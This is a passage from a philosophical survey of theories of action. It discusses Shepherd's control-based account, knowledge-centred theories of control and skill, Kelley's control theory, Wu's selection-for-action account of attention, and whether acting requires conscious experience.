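Pavese also argues that the account leads to an infinite regress. Planning seems to be an action. If every action requires control and control requires a plan, then planning requires an earlier plan, which requires earlier planning, and so on. Shepherd could deny that planning is an action, but Pavese thinks a theory of how actions differ from mere happenings should not require this denial.

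The objection seems weaker than the one about the lottery, because the definition of control requires a plan-state, not an act of planning. Shepherd notes that people acquire some plan-states very quickly and some involuntarily, as when someone ducks. He also argues that deliberation is not essential to agency. He imagines a being, Al, who knows everything and is perfectly rational. Al sees at a glance what to do and forms the right intention, so he never has to deliberate. People deliberate because their knowledge is limited and scattered and their aims conflict.

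People do often plan deliberately. A woman who uses a map to choose a route is acting, and on Shepherd's account she needs a plan-state to do so. But that plan-state could be a simple intention to find the quickest way home, which came to her without any planning as she got into the car. The regress would continue only if every plan-state had to result from an earlier act of planning, and nothing in Shepherd's definitions implies that.

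Pavese notes that one way of dealing with Alvin would make the regress worse. Shepherd could say that people can plan only actions, and that losing a lottery is not an action. But he would then need a richer notion of planning, closer to something an agent does, which would make it harder to deny that every plan requires planning.

### Control without an agent

Shepherd holds that everything an agent does involves control, but not that everything with control is an agent. Machines and subsystems inside a person can have control in the engineer's sense. Shepherd remarks in passing that the computers that now beat the best human chess players are "arguably not agents", despite their near-perfect success rate at chess.

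In chapter 6 of *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd asks what else an agent needs. He suggests, as a perspective rather than a definition, that agents are systems to which we can apply standards of behaviour, and which can meet some of them. These need not be standards of rationality. The paramecium, a single-celled organism, backs away from an obstacle and sets off again in a slightly different, random direction. It isn't reasoning, but a biologist can still treat avoiding obstacles as a standard for it, because avoiding them may help it survive and reproduce.

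Meeting a standard is not enough for agency, however. Shepherd imagines a system that needs to fall into a small gap but can only move blindly in one direction along a surface. Very occasionally it falls in, but he denies that this is even a step towards agency. The paramecium comes closer, since its movements make sense in light of its needs and succeed fairly reliably. The philosopher Tyler Burge counts it as a primitive agent. Shepherd expects many people to disagree and does not settle the question himself.

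An animal that can represent objects and goals sets some of its own standards, and can fail to meet them. But it may succeed only in familiar circumstances. According to a well-known account, a digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and then comes out to pull the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again, however often this happens. Shepherd warns that real wasps may be more complicated. Even if the account is accurate, he doesn't conclude that the wasp isn't an agent, since people also reason badly in some circumstances. Animals with more sophisticated minds can meet their standards in a wider range of circumstances, and some can reflect on the standards themselves.

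Paul reads the chapter as placing the lower limit of agency somewhere between the paramecium and the wasp. She objects that, until this point in the book, Shepherd says almost nothing about why a plan-state belongs to the agent, although his account of intentional action depends on it. He also says very little about acting for reasons, which many philosophers consider central to the subject. Shepherd replies that he is interested in what intentional action is, not directly in how we explain it, and that his results could form part of a fuller theory of rational agents. This is a fair answer about reasons, but it leaves ownership unexplained. Without an account of which states are the agent's, we cannot tell from a success rate whether the agent or something inside the agent is in control.

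### Where experience comes in

Shepherd's definitions of control, non-deviant causation and intentional action don't mention experience. A state counts as a plan-state because of what it represents, what it causes and whose state it is. Even pain, which he mentions as a possible plan-state, would count because it arguably has content like a command, not because it hurts.

Shepherd also doesn't require agents to be aware of what they are doing. He takes an example from Mele, who emails his daughter to make her laugh. When she opens the message and laughs, Mele doesn't know it is happening, but he makes her laugh intentionally. This example shows only that someone can do something intentionally without being aware of it at the time. Mele presumably had plenty of experiences while writing the email.

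Shepherd discusses conscious awareness in chapter 8, including Hanna Pickard's work on bodily experience and Christopher Peacocke's on awareness of acting. The discussion concerns how people know what they are doing, which he treats as a way of acting well, not as a condition of acting at all. In Paul's summary, Shepherd allows a person's experience of acting to inform her judgements about what she is doing. But on his view, she is entitled to those judgements because of her control over her own practical reasoning.

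Someone who thinks that acting requires experience could accept every success rate in Shepherd's account and still disagree with him about agents. She could argue that a state belongs to an agent, and not just to a mechanism inside it, only if the agent has experiences. Shepherd's intuitive list of the agent's own states does not rule this out, because intentions, beliefs and fears are all states of creatures we normally take to have experiences.

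## Whether control requires knowledge, and what skill adds

Pavese's remedy for the lottery case is part of a theory of control she developed with Bob Beddor. Carter and Shepherd (2023) set out and reject this theory in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*. On this theory, someone controls what she is doing if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this by exercising her knowledge of how to do it. Beddor and Pavese also hold that people control whatever they do intentionally. It follows that nobody does anything intentionally without knowing that she is doing it.

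Both sides agree that control rules out luck. Shepherd holds that reliable success is enough to rule it out, even if the agent knows nothing about how reliable she is, whereas Beddor and Pavese hold that only knowledge rules it out.

### The deer behind the decoy

In Beddor and Pavese's main example, Artemis is hunting and sees what looks like a deer. She shoots at it expertly. It is a papier-mâché decoy, good enough to fool anyone, but a real deer happens to be standing directly behind it, and the arrow passes through the decoy into the deer. Artemis believed with good reason that she was shooting a deer, and she was, but she didn't know it because her belief was true only by luck. Beddor and Pavese conclude that because she lacked this knowledge, shooting the deer was not under her control.

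Carter and Shepherd agree that Artemis neither knew that she was shooting a deer nor had control over doing so, but they deny that her lack of knowledge explains her lack of control. Her success was also unreliable. If the deer had wandered a few feet to one side, the same shot would have hit only papier-mâché. We therefore can't tell from the example whether she lacked control because she lacked knowledge or because she was unlikely to succeed.

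To separate the two explanations, suppose a gamekeeper always tethers a deer behind each decoy. Artemis now hits a deer every time, still believing that the decoy is the deer. Shepherd discusses a similar case, in which Robin shoots at a target around a bend. A strange wind blows his arrow off course, and then the arrow's tail grazes a tree, which puts it back on course. Shepherd says that if the wind and the tree always work this way, Robin hits the target intentionally, and that we resist saying so only because we imagine they might not. By the same reasoning, Artemis would control hitting the tethered deer. This is harder to accept because Robin, unlike Artemis, is shooting at the thing he hits.

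Pavese's review, *The Shape of Agency by Joshua Shepherd*, takes another case of reliable success through a mistake from Katherine Hawley. Susie annoys Joe whenever she smokes, and she thinks the smoking annoys him. He is actually annoyed by her tapping on the packet, which she always does when she smokes. Pavese denies that Susie annoys Joe intentionally, because her plan involves a false belief. Shepherd could agree without requiring knowledge, if he required a plan to work roughly as it represents. But Robin's plan didn't include the tree, so this requirement would have to allow some departures from the plan but not others.

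### Control when failure was close

Carter and Shepherd then change the hunt so that Artemis has control but apparently not knowledge. She sees ten real deer, picks one and hits it, unaware that invisible force fields protect the other nine. Many philosophers would say that she does not know she is shooting a deer, because she could so easily have been wrong. They say the same of someone who looks at the only real barn in a district full of convincing barn façades. Yet Artemis's shot seems as well controlled as any other. Ernest Sosa's trainee pilot, Simone, is in a similar position. Her instructors strap sleeping trainees into cockpits, and when she wakes she cannot tell whether she is in a real plane or a simulator. This time the plane is real, and she shoots her targets accurately.

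Someone can control what she is doing even if she could easily have failed to finish it. Suppose she is dancing the macarena while, on the other side of the world, a maniac tosses a coin to decide whether to blow up the planet. The coin lands tails, and the planet survives. The dancer could easily have failed to finish, but she still controlled her steps. So if Beddor and Pavese deny that Artemis and Simone have control, they need a better reason than that both could easily have failed.

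They could instead say that Artemis and Simone do know what they are doing. Surveys give this some support, since people without training in the theory of knowledge tend to say that the person looking at the real barn knows it is a barn. Carter and Shepherd therefore turn to cases in which even experts usually fail. One season, the golfer Justin Rose holed 43% of his putts of 10 to 15 feet, the best rate on the professional tour. When one went in, he had surely exercised a good deal of control, but it is hard to believe he knew, as he struck the ball, that he was holing it.

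A weaker theory would require only that Rose know he is taking some suitable means, such as hitting the ball along a certain line. Carter and Shepherd answer that the means can be risky too. A footballer may manage to put the right spin on a free kick only 65% of the time. She presumably knows that she is kicking the ball, but they see no reason why every controlled action must include a part safe enough for the agent to know she is doing it. Ordinary human actions usually do include such a part. Davidson's man making ten carbon copies knows that he is writing, but this knowledge does little to explain his control over the tenth copy.

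Pavese, who thinks that degrees of belief can amount to knowledge, could also reply that Rose might know he has a fair chance of holing the putt. But Alvin, who buys a lottery ticket hoping to lose, also knows that he will very probably lose. If knowing the chances were enough for control, Alvin would control losing, and the theory was attractive because it implied that he does not.

Pavese could insist that the knowledge must come from exercising know-how and not from reading the odds. That might exclude Alvin, but the reply then depends on what exercising know-how is. Carter and Shepherd argue that it involves carrying out an intention in the right way, rather than through an attack of nerves. The natural explanation of "the right way" is that the agent is in control, which makes the theory circular. They think that control explains know-how, rather than the other way round. Jim believes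 that he can climb a wall by any of three routes, but two of them are beyond his abilities. He knows how to climb it only by the third, plausibly because that is the only route on which he has enough control.

### Acting without belief

If knowledge involves belief, as Pavese thinks, then an intentional action without the relevant belief would directly refute the theory. Shepherd borrows an example from Alfred Mele, who heard a knock at his office door and answered it. Mele intended to answer it, but he doesn't recall believing that he would probably succeed, and he sees no role for such a belief. Shepherd concludes that an agent doesn't need to believe that he will probably succeed, as long as he doesn't believe that he will probably fail.

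Pavese replies that intending to answer a door may already involve believing that one is likely to answer it. Many philosophers accept this. Mele's failure to remember the belief is only weak evidence that he lacked it, since it could have been tacit, like the belief of Taylor's man in the collapsing chair.

Carter and Shepherd's case of a paralysed patient avoids this reply, because the patient has the belief but no good reason for it. Doctors have paralysed his hand and cut off its sensory feedback. He believes, from bad information, that the paralysis will end at noon. By chance it does, and he then clenches his fist without looking, believing that he is doing so. Beddor and Pavese doubt that he clenches it intentionally, since he gets no feedback from his hand. Carter and Shepherd answer that people who have permanently lost such feedback can still clench their fists on purpose. This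 seems right, and it makes the case a serious counterexample.

Another of Shepherd's cases, about two sprinters, is less successful. Dan and Dave have had the same training and have exactly the same beliefs about how to sprint, but only Dan can run 100 metres in under ten seconds, perhaps because his calf muscles are more elastic. Shepherd infers that beliefs are not needed to explain intentional success. But the case shows only that beliefs do not explain the difference between the two men. Both may still need those beliefs to succeed, just as both need lungs, which may not explain the difference either. The case is a stronger objection to the requirement that agents know what they are doing, because the men's coach keeps their times secret. If Dan intentionally runs a sub-ten-second race, as Shepherd thinks, he does so without knowing it.

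### What makes someone skilled

Control over single actions doesn't make someone skilled. Shepherd imagines a basketball player, Fish, who carries out his plans almost perfectly. He fakes right, waits for his opponent to follow and goes left. But Fish doesn't understand basketball, so his plans are poor and his elegant moves rarely help his team.

Shepherd defines skill relative to a domain, such as chess, surgery or teaching, which has its own standards of success. An agent is skilled in a domain if she succeeds often enough by its standards, and does so because she is good at forming plans and has control over her behaviour. Skill comes in degrees along three dimensions: how often she reaches a goal, how many of the domain's goals she can reach, and how wide a range of circumstances she can reach them in. A tennis player who wins constantly on clay and loses on grass reaches her goal often,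 but in a narrow range of circumstances.

The definition doesn't require knowledge, though Shepherd thinks most complex human skills involve a lot of it. He describes an animal that has never met another animal or considered how to defend its burrow. When an intruder appears, the animal's perceptual system detects a threat and triggers a plan. The animal lowers its brow, thins its lips and flares its nostrils, which very reliably drives intruders away. Shepherd counts it as skilled at defending its burrow, although it has no beliefs about how to do so.

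Pavese objects that skilled agents differ from "highly reliable automata" in being able to adapt to new situations, and that adapting takes knowledge. The evidence is the Novel Tool Test, discussed by Georg Goldenberg in 2013, in which people who are good at a task with a familiar tool have to do it with an unfamiliar one, such as turning a screw with a coin instead of a screwdriver. According to the leading theories, those who pass generalise from what they know about how familiar tools work. A coin has a thin, rigid edge like a screwdriver's blade, so it should fit the slot. Pavese adds, much as Frost did about control, that a success rate measured in new situations would not explain how the agent adapts to them.

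This is a good objection to treating success rates as a complete theory of skill, but a weaker argument that skill requires knowledge in the philosopher's strict sense. If a woman learned how screws work from a manual that was correct only because of a misprint, many philosophers would deny that she knows how they work, but she would turn one with a coin just as well. The test suggests that adapting takes accurate, general information about tools, which need not amount to knowledge.

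Some adaptation may not require a belief that the method will work. Carter and Shepherd imagine the baseball player Ichiro facing a pitcher who throws underarm, a delivery he has never seen. He has no idea whether his usual way of batting will work, but he tries it and hits the first pitch. His quick reflexes and attention mean the hit is not just luck. Pavese could answer that Ichiro is applying an old method, whereas the person with the coin has to work out a new one.

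Pavese also holds that any genuine skill can improve through verbal instruction, and cites studies of swimming, surgery and music. Taken strictly, this would mean that Shepherd's burrow-dweller and every other animal without language have no skills. The studies show only that instruction helps people.

Skilled performance also depends on processes that people do not direct in detail. Shepherd cites the philosopher Ellen Fridland, and Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, for the claim that human control of action has several levels. The lower levels, which execute and adapt movements, are partly independent and can work against what the person intends. Shepherd leaves open whether motor commands are ever part of the agent's own plan.

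### Movement controlled by the mover

In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley is more willing to count low-level states as the agent's own. A pianist playing the *Moonlight Sonata* may not know exactly how one of her fingers is moving, but a motor representation specifies the movement and serves her intention to play the piece. Kelley therefore counts the precise movement as her action, though not as an intentional one.

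Kelley defines action as movement that the mover controls, where "movement" includes mental changes. Control has three conditions:

1. The agent has an aim, which means that some state of hers represents the movement as to be realised.
2. Her success is not an accident.
3. Her aim helps to explain this non-accidental success, and the rest of the explanation lies mostly in her own body and mind or in something outside them that she is using as a means.

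The third condition excludes a case in which a mind-reading doctor learns that you intend to kick and taps your knee to make you do it. If you knew about the doctor and relied on the tap, Kelley would say that you and the doctor both controlled the kick.

Kelley's account is close to Shepherd's, with aims in place of plan-states, but it is broader because it accepts either of two tests for control. Shepherd's test is success across varied circumstances, and Bishop's is success as the agent's aim varies. One basketball player can make a free throw even when she is cold or tired. Another can choose whether the ball drops straight in or bounces in off the backboard, but only under very precise conditions. Kelley holds that both players have control, though of different kinds, and that Pavese's theory describes at most one further kind.

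The breadth of Kelley's account leads to some awkward results. Kelley allows that Davidson's unnerved climber has a small degree of control over dropping his companion, since his aim and his own shaking hands explain the fall. Kelley also counts foreseen side effects as actions, arguing that the agent sees them as something to be brought about. This seems strained for Shepherd's sniper, who has no plan to alert the enemy. Like Shepherd, Kelley requires the aim to belong to the agent but leaves what this takes for further work.

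### Does the knowledge have to be conscious?

A system without experience would fail Beddor and Pavese's test only if it could not have knowledge. Pavese requires knowledge because it makes success more than luck and lets people adapt and learn from instruction. A state could do all this by carrying accurate information that the system uses in planning, whether or not the state involves experience. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have beliefs would disagree, but Pavese's review argues neither for nor against that view. Its contrast with automata concerns their inability to adapt, not their lack of experience.

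Shepherd does not argue the point either. He stays neutral on whether knowledge of action is a belief, an intention or a state of its own kind. He says that not every action involves an experience of acting, but an agent could lack that experience and still have others. Carter and Shepherd set aside experiments on control without awareness, partly because interpreting them would require an account of how know-how relates to conscious awareness.

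Kelley comes closest to taking a position. Aims can be unconscious, so someone who sabotages a friendship from a motive she would sincerely deny may still be acting. But intentional action requires some conscious access to what one is doing, though not knowledge of it. Kelley does not say whether this access must involve experience or only the availability of information, which Block called access-consciousness. Kelley also leaves open whether "non-sentient" things such as heating systems act, because they may not represent anything as to be done, and any aims they have may belong to their builders. Neither reason concerns experience, so a theorist who thinks that aims require it would need a separate argument.

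## Wu's account: acting as selecting what guides a response

Feedback can keep a movement on course towards a target, but it doesn't explain why the movement has that target and not another. The philosopher Wayne Wu makes this question central. On his account, an agent acts when one of the many things she perceives or remembers comes to guide one of the many responses open to her. He developed the account in a series of papers and states its current version in his book *Movements of the Mind* (2023).

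### The Many-Many Problem

A woman is sitting at a table with a cup and a book on it, and she can reach either object with either hand.

| | Left hand | Right hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cup** | Cup with left hand | Cup with right hand |
| **Book** | Book with left hand | Book with right hand |

An agent with two hands and two objects has 2 × 2 = 4 possible pairings. With six objects, and three things she could do to each with either hand, she would have 6 × 2 × 3 = 36. Wu makes the same point with two balls and two legs in *Attention as Selection for Action*. He calls the set of pairings open to an agent at a given time her behavioural space. To act, she must take some path through this space, and Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem.

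Strictly, the inputs are psychological states, such as her seeing the cup, not the cup itself. Only some of what she sees matters. The position of the handle should guide her fingers, but the colour of the cup need not. The problem also arises in thought. Someone trying to recall the capital of Germany has to draw on what she remembers about Germany, not France.

On Wu's account, selection would be necessary even if minds could process everything at once. If the woman could work out all four reaches at the same moment, each hand could still go to only one object, so she could carry out at most two of them.

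### Which error to correct

A thermostat does not have this problem, because each temperature reading allows only one of its two responses. If the dial is set to 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the heating on when the room is at 17 and off when the room is at 21.

Suppose a homing missile detects one ship 10 degrees to its left and another 10 degrees to its right. Steering left reduces one error and increases the other. If the missile adds the two corrections, they cancel and it flies between the ships. Feedback can guide it to either ship only after something selects which error to correct. Powers's subjects likewise had to choose one of their four cursors before they could hold it steady.

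Selection can also occur without later correction. The snake's strike was awkward for the feedback analysis but fits Wu's account easily, because even if there are two frogs, the sight of one of them guides the strike.

Selection alone is not enough for action. Engineers could give the missile a rule to steer for the larger ship, and it would then select a target. But Wu denies that a machine that sorts gum balls by size attends to anything or acts intentionally. His account concerns selection by a subject, whose inputs are mental states. To act, the missile would also have to meet that condition.

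### Intention as a bias

On Wu's account, the woman takes the cup and not the book because of her intention. In *Experts and Deviants*, Wu compares an intention to railway switches, which alter the course of trains. Her intention to pick up the cup strengthens the connection between seeing the cup and reaching for it, which makes that pairing more likely than the others. If she decides to pick up the book instead, the strengths of the connections change. Wu thinks of an intention as a lasting state, because a person who decided last week to finish a report usually doesn't decide again when she sits down to write it. Causal theorists have often treated an intention instead as an event that sets off the movement.

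Wu's main illustration is an experiment that Alfred Yarbus published in 1967. Yarbus recorded people's eye movements as they looked at a painting of a family in a room. When he asked them to remember the clothes, their eyes lingered on the figures. When he asked them to remember the objects in the room, they looked at the objects, and when he asked how long one man had been away, they looked at the faces. The painting stayed the same, so the change in instructions presumably changed where people looked.

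Something similar happens in single neurons. A neuron in the visual system responds to one region of the visual field, and if two objects fall in that region, its response is roughly a weighted average of its responses to each. For example, a neuron that fires 40 times a second for one object and 10 for the other might fire 25 times a second for both. If the animal has to act on the first object, the rate can move towards 40, as if the second object were absent.

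Other factors besides intentions have this kind of influence. In *Prècis of Movements of the Mind*, Wu defines a bias as an internal factor that gives one possible action priority over others and, if the agent takes that action, explains why. For example, someone chairing questions after a lecture may keep picking professors before students without meaning to. A rule that students go first gives the chair an intention that works against this bias.

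Antonia Peacocke (2024) argues in *Problems for Selection Problems* that such an account leads to a regress. Someone who acts on an intention has to solve further selection problems about how to carry it out, and this threatens the possibility of acting at all. The intention to take the cup, for instance, leaves open which grip to use. The regress would be serious if each selection were a separate action, but Wu says that the agent does not have to select before she acts. The woman selects the cup in that her seeing it guides her hand. Habit or her motor system can settle the grip without a further intention.

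### Attention as selection for action

According to Wu, attending to something is selecting it to guide a response. If the woman uses sight to guide her reach for the cup, she is visually attending to it. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu argues only that selecting something to guide a response is enough for attending to it. If every action involves such selection, then every action involves attention.

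Wu draws on how psychologists study attention. To make people attend to one of two voices, one in each ear, an experimenter asks them to repeat what that voice says. If they do, the experimenter takes them to have attended to it and requires nothing more. Researchers have adapted tasks of this kind and attributed spatial attention even to bees, which lack a neocortex, the part of the brain that most research on primate attention has focused on.

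Critics offer everyday examples of selection without attention. Sebastian Watzl describes someone who comes home and flicks a familiar light switch while thinking about something else. Cat Saint-Croix points out that people climbing stairs use the distance to the next step to place their feet, but are almost never conscious of doing so. Wu replies that people in such cases attend automatically and don't notice. People move their eyes one to three times a second and are unaware of most of these movements. So even if we don't seem to be attending on the stairs, that is weak evidence that we aren't.

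Denis Buehler appeals to laboratory evidence instead. When people watch a rapid series of images for two targets, noticing the first often makes them miss the second, an effect called the attentional blink. In a 2009 study by Joo and colleagues, the second target was a pair of arrays of circles, and people could still report which array's circles were larger on average. Buehler concludes that they selected this information without attention. But as Wu points out, Joo and colleagues ruled out only *focused* attention, and wrote that people do best at this task when their attention is distributed.

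These replies do more to defend Wu's use of the word "attention" than to rule out other uses. Someone could agree that the sight of the step guides the climber's foot and still reserve "attention" for something narrower. The choice of word matters less for a theory of action, and in *Experts and Deviants* Wu allows readers to call the same capacity "task-relevant selectivity" if they prefer.

### Control and automaticity, feature by feature

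Psychologists commonly divide mental processes into controlled and automatic ones. In *Wu, Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, a summary of the book's first chapter, Wu finds a paradox in this division. Intentional actions involve both control and a great deal of automaticity, yet the two are supposed to be incompatible.

His solution is to apply both terms to the features of an action and not to the action as a whole. An action is controlled with respect to a feature if it has that feature because the agent intended it to, and the intention played the appropriate causal role. All its other features are automatic. One reach for a cup might have these features:

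| Feature of the reach | Does she intend it? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It is directed at the cup | Yes | Controlled |
| It takes 0.8 seconds | No | Automatic |
| It turns her wrist by 30 degrees | No | Automatic |

If a physiotherapist had asked her to turn her wrist by exactly 30 degrees, and she had done so because she intended to, the angle of the turn would have been controlled too.

With practice, a feature of an action can go from controlled to automatic. Wu describes a beginner on the violin who has to intend to hold the bow in a certain way and to put her finger in a certain place. An expert does most of this automatically, which leaves her free to control other features of her playing.

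Wu's definitions have some odd consequences. Accidents count as automatic because nobody intends them. The expert has less control over her grip on the bow than the beginner, although in an ordinary sense she has far more, and she would also have more by Shepherd's measure if both had a plan for the bow. In a review of *Movements of the Mind*, Shepherd asks whether philosophers who use these terms differently are mistaken or discussing a different topic. The second seems more likely, because Wu defines what an agent's intention contributes to a particular action, while Shepherd measures how reliably an agent can carry out a plan.

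### Pure reflexes

A pure reflex connects a stimulus to only one response, so there is nothing to select. In a 2011 paper that Shepherd quotes, Wu imagines creatures that have only such reflexes and concludes that they never act. This seems to imply that pupil movements are not actions, though the feedback analysis put them in the same class as hailing a taxi.

But a bright torch can also make a woman shield her eyes or turn her head, so several responses to the light are possible. To avoid counting the narrowing of her pupils as an action, Wu must say that the state controlling them is either different from the visual state that guides her hand or not a state of hers at all.

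He does have an argument about which selections belong to the agent. For a person to grasp a glass accurately, her visual system must register its exact dimensions, which her intention does not specify. Wu argues that if only a subsystem selected this information, and its selecting did not amount to her selecting anything, then the way she perceives the glass would not be guiding her grasp, although we agreed that it was. So the subsystem's selection must constitute hers, or at least be enough for it. This is persuasive about grasping, but it assumes that grasping is something she does, so it can't show why the narrowing of her pupils is not something she does.

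In 2016 Carolyn Dicey Jennings and Bence Nanay argued that there can be action without attention, with examples in which, they claimed, an agent acts without facing a Many-Many Problem. Wu replied in *Action always involves attention* (2019) that they had misunderstood what he means by a pure reflex. A case from his *Experts and Deviants* illustrates the issue. An expert fencer is in a toy shop when her niece lunges at her with a toy sword, and she parries without forming any intention to. Wu counts this as skilled action, although it resembles a reflex. If she could also have stepped back, her training made one of several responses much more likely, and she still solved a selection problem. If her training had left her no alternative, his account would imply that she didn't act, which is hard to accept because the parry would be just as skilful.

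Wu can partly answer this, since he counts doing nothing as an alternative. An agent with one object in front of her and one thing she can do with it can still leave it alone. But Peacocke argues that some intentional actions are causally necessitated, so that no alternative was causally possible. She also thinks that comparing actions with reflexes fails to show that actions require alternatives. The second criticism seems right. Reflexes differ from actions in other ways too, such as being insensitive to what the agent intends, and one of these differences might explain why they aren't actions.

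The first criticism depends on what "possible" means. Wu describes a behavioural space as a complex disposition, and a disposition can exist even if nothing will trigger it. A match that is certain to stay in its box is still flammable. In this sense, it may be possible for a woman to leave the cup alone even if she was always going to pick it up. *Movements of the Mind* still defends the claim that every action solves a selection problem, but Wu also offers doubters the weaker claim that most actions of interest to philosophers do. The weaker claim is safer, but it cannot distinguish acting from merely moving.

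### Shepherd's objection about deviance

Wu's definition of control refers to an intention's "appropriate causal role", so he needs to exclude deviant causation. He discusses Roderick Chisholm's example of a nephew whose intention to murder his uncle agitates him so much that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Wu explains that the intention did not direct the nephew's attention to his uncle, so the sight of his uncle did not guide his driving. Davidson's climber is similar. Relaxing his grip on purpose would use information about the current state of his hand, but his nervousness loosens it without using that information.

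On this view, an agent exerts control when her intention solves the Many-Many Problem by directing "appropriate attention-mediated coupling", where coupling means that an input guides a response. The view also plausibly implies, without counting his successes, that Shepherd's baseball player, Frankie, lacked control. Frankie shut his eyes, so the sight of the ball could not guide his swing.

Shepherd doubts that one link between intention and attention, found in some human actions, could set the standard for every kind of agent and action. His more serious objection is that Wu assumes what he needs to explain when he calls the coupling "appropriate". If some couplings are deviant, Wu has to say which are not, and he hasn't. If any coupling is appropriate as long as the behaviour matches the intention, the word adds nothing, and there is no reason to think attention is immune to the flaws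 that affect intention.

A variation on Chisholm's case shows the difficulty. Suppose the nephew's intention makes him so nervous that he stares at every pedestrian. His gaze lands on his uncle, and because drivers tend to steer where they look, he runs his uncle over. His intention has affected his attention, and his attention has guided the car. Wu can answer that the *content* of the intention must bias attention, and he says something like this about a nephew whose attention is caught by his uncle's brightly coloured coat. But the nervous nephew is nervous because of what he intends, so the content of his intention does bias his attention. Wu would have to add that it must do so "in the right way", the phrase he hoped to replace.

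Wu's later view, in his summary of the 2023 book, is that intentions are parts of actions rather than causes of them, and that they bias how the agent solves the selection problem. This doesn't answer Shepherd, because an intention could presumably bias the solution through nervousness whether it is a part of the action or a cause of it. Wu's account is therefore better at showing what goes wrong in familiar cases of deviance than at defining what non-deviant action requires.

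### Whether experience comes back in

Wu says outright that neither the inputs to action nor the responses have to be conscious, though some of his wording suggests that acting requires experience. *Experts and Deviants* identifies the inputs with "perceptual experiences" and endorses much of William James's description of attention, which treats the concentration of consciousness as essential to attention. But the same paper allows attention to be unconscious, and Wu takes from James the idea of selecting one thing in order to deal with it. In his later summary, the input may be an attitude or an experience. He defines intention by its role in biasing selection, and his comparison of intention with working memory does not add a requirement of experience.

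Wu's main evidence comes from GY, a man with blindsight. In 1999 Robert Kentridge and colleagues asked him to keep his eyes on a central point while cues indicated, sometimes wrongly, where a target would appear in his blind field. GY reported the targets better than chance, and the cues affected his responses in the way psychologists normally take to show spatial attention. He said he had no visual experience of the targets. Wu concludes that GY attended to them and selected them for action without experiencing them.

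This conclusion relies on GY's report of his own experience. Wu has since raised concerns about using introspective reports to argue for unconscious vision, so the case is less secure than he first thought. GY also has many other experiences, so his example shows at most that a person need not experience the particular thing that guides her response.

Wu also argues that experience is not enough for attention. He imagines a creature that is aware of three objects, all equally salient to it, when a fourth appears. Even if the new object looked more vivid than the others, this would only change how things appeared to the creature. The creature would be attending to the new object only if it could select that object for a response.

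So none of Wu's definitions requires experience, but they do require a subject with mental states. As with Shepherd's account, a critic could reply that only a being with experiences can be a subject.

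## The view that acting requires experience

Frankfurt, Shepherd and Wu all distinguish what an agent does from what a mechanism inside her does, but none fully explains the difference. Philosophers who think that acting requires experience offer an explanation. Some hold that every action comes with an experience of performing it. Others hold only that a being with no experiences cannot act, so a conscious person could do some things without experiencing herself doing them.

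### The experience of acting

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes two kinds of intention in *Intention and action*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Intentionality*. A person forms a prior intention before acting, sometimes days before. An intention in action is part of the action and causes the bodily movement. A man who starts pacing around a room on the spur of the moment has an intention in action but no prior intention.

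Searle presents the intention in action as an experience of acting, and two cases help to isolate it. William James described a man with no feeling in his arm who tries to raise it, with his eyes closed, while someone holds it down. He has the experience of acting and thinks he has raised his arm, so he is surprised to find that it hasn't moved. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move by stimulating their motor cortex during surgery. The patients had no experience of acting and said that Penfield had done it. Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the rising of the arm from the raising of it, and these cases suggest that the answer is an experience of acting.

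Terence Horgan, John Tienson and George Graham argue that when a woman raises her arm, she experiences herself as the source of the movement, rather than experiencing a desire of hers as causing the arm to go up. Their account would explain why Davidson's climber isn't acting when his hand opens. He might notice his want, his attack of nerves and his opening hand, and even that each led to the next, without experiencing himself as letting go. However, Horgan, Tienson and Graham mainly defend the existence of this experience, and concluding that nobody could act without it takes a further step.

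The cases from James and Penfield do not show that acting requires experience. Penfield's patients lacked the experience of acting, but they also had no intention to move and no control over the movement. Either the lack of intention or the lack of control could explain why they weren't acting.

Searle later put less weight on how acting feels. *The Phenomenological Illusion* (Searle, 2005) criticises philosophers who suppose that whatever we don't experience has no reality in the mind. Searle usually walks to the door without thinking about it, but he could concentrate on every step. The two walks feel different, yet he considers both intentional, because each succeeds only if his intention in action causes his legs to move. He adds that people typically do not experience this causal condition. On this account, something is an intention in action because of the conditions under which it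 succeeds, many of which the agent does not feel.

The timing of the experience is another difficulty. *First Person Awareness of Agency* describes models on which the sense of agency arises when sensory feedback matches the brain's prediction. Feedback from a movement can arrive only after the movement has started. If the woman was already raising her arm by then, the experience can't have made the start of the movement her doing. A defender of the view would have to base the experience on something earlier, such as the command to the muscles.

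### Tongues, drivers and the margins of awareness

Brian O'Shaughnessy's example of idle tongue movements is a more direct challenge. A woman absorbed in a book notices that her tongue has been moving about in her mouth. She was moving it herself, not by reflex, but she had no purpose in doing so and didn't know she was doing it. O'Shaughnessy called such acts sub-intentional. Cunning (1999), in *Agency and Consciousness*, argues against Searle that agents are unaware of some of their actions. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the more familiar example of drivers who are unaware of every press of the brake or turn of the wheel.

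Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, answers cases of this kind, such as pacing, doodling and tapping one's fingers. He agrees that these are actions, since a man pacing while lost in thought would stop if he saw a venomous snake in the corner. But Bayne thinks the man has a background awareness of pacing all along. People can have an experience without focusing on it, and they may forget it almost at once. The philosopher David Armstrong described a long-distance lorry driver who suddenly "comes to" and cannot recall the last stretch of road. The driver may have experienced that stretch and then forgotten it.

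This reply makes the examples inconclusive, but it also makes Bayne's own claim hard to check. To find out whether she has been feeling her tongue move, the woman has to attend to it, and then she will feel it whether or not she did before. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, calling it undeniable that people are conscious of acting voluntarily but allowing that some actions may have no conscious volition as a part or a cause.

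Even if the woman felt nothing in her tongue, she was conscious and enjoying her book. Her case counts against the claim that every action comes with an experience of performing it, but it doesn't show that a being with no experiences could act.

### The anarchic hand

Bayne's main argument concerns what makes a state the agent's own. He defines a volition, roughly, as a representation that starts and guides behaviour. Unlike an intention, which can last through a night's sleep, a volition exists only while it is affecting what someone thinks or does.

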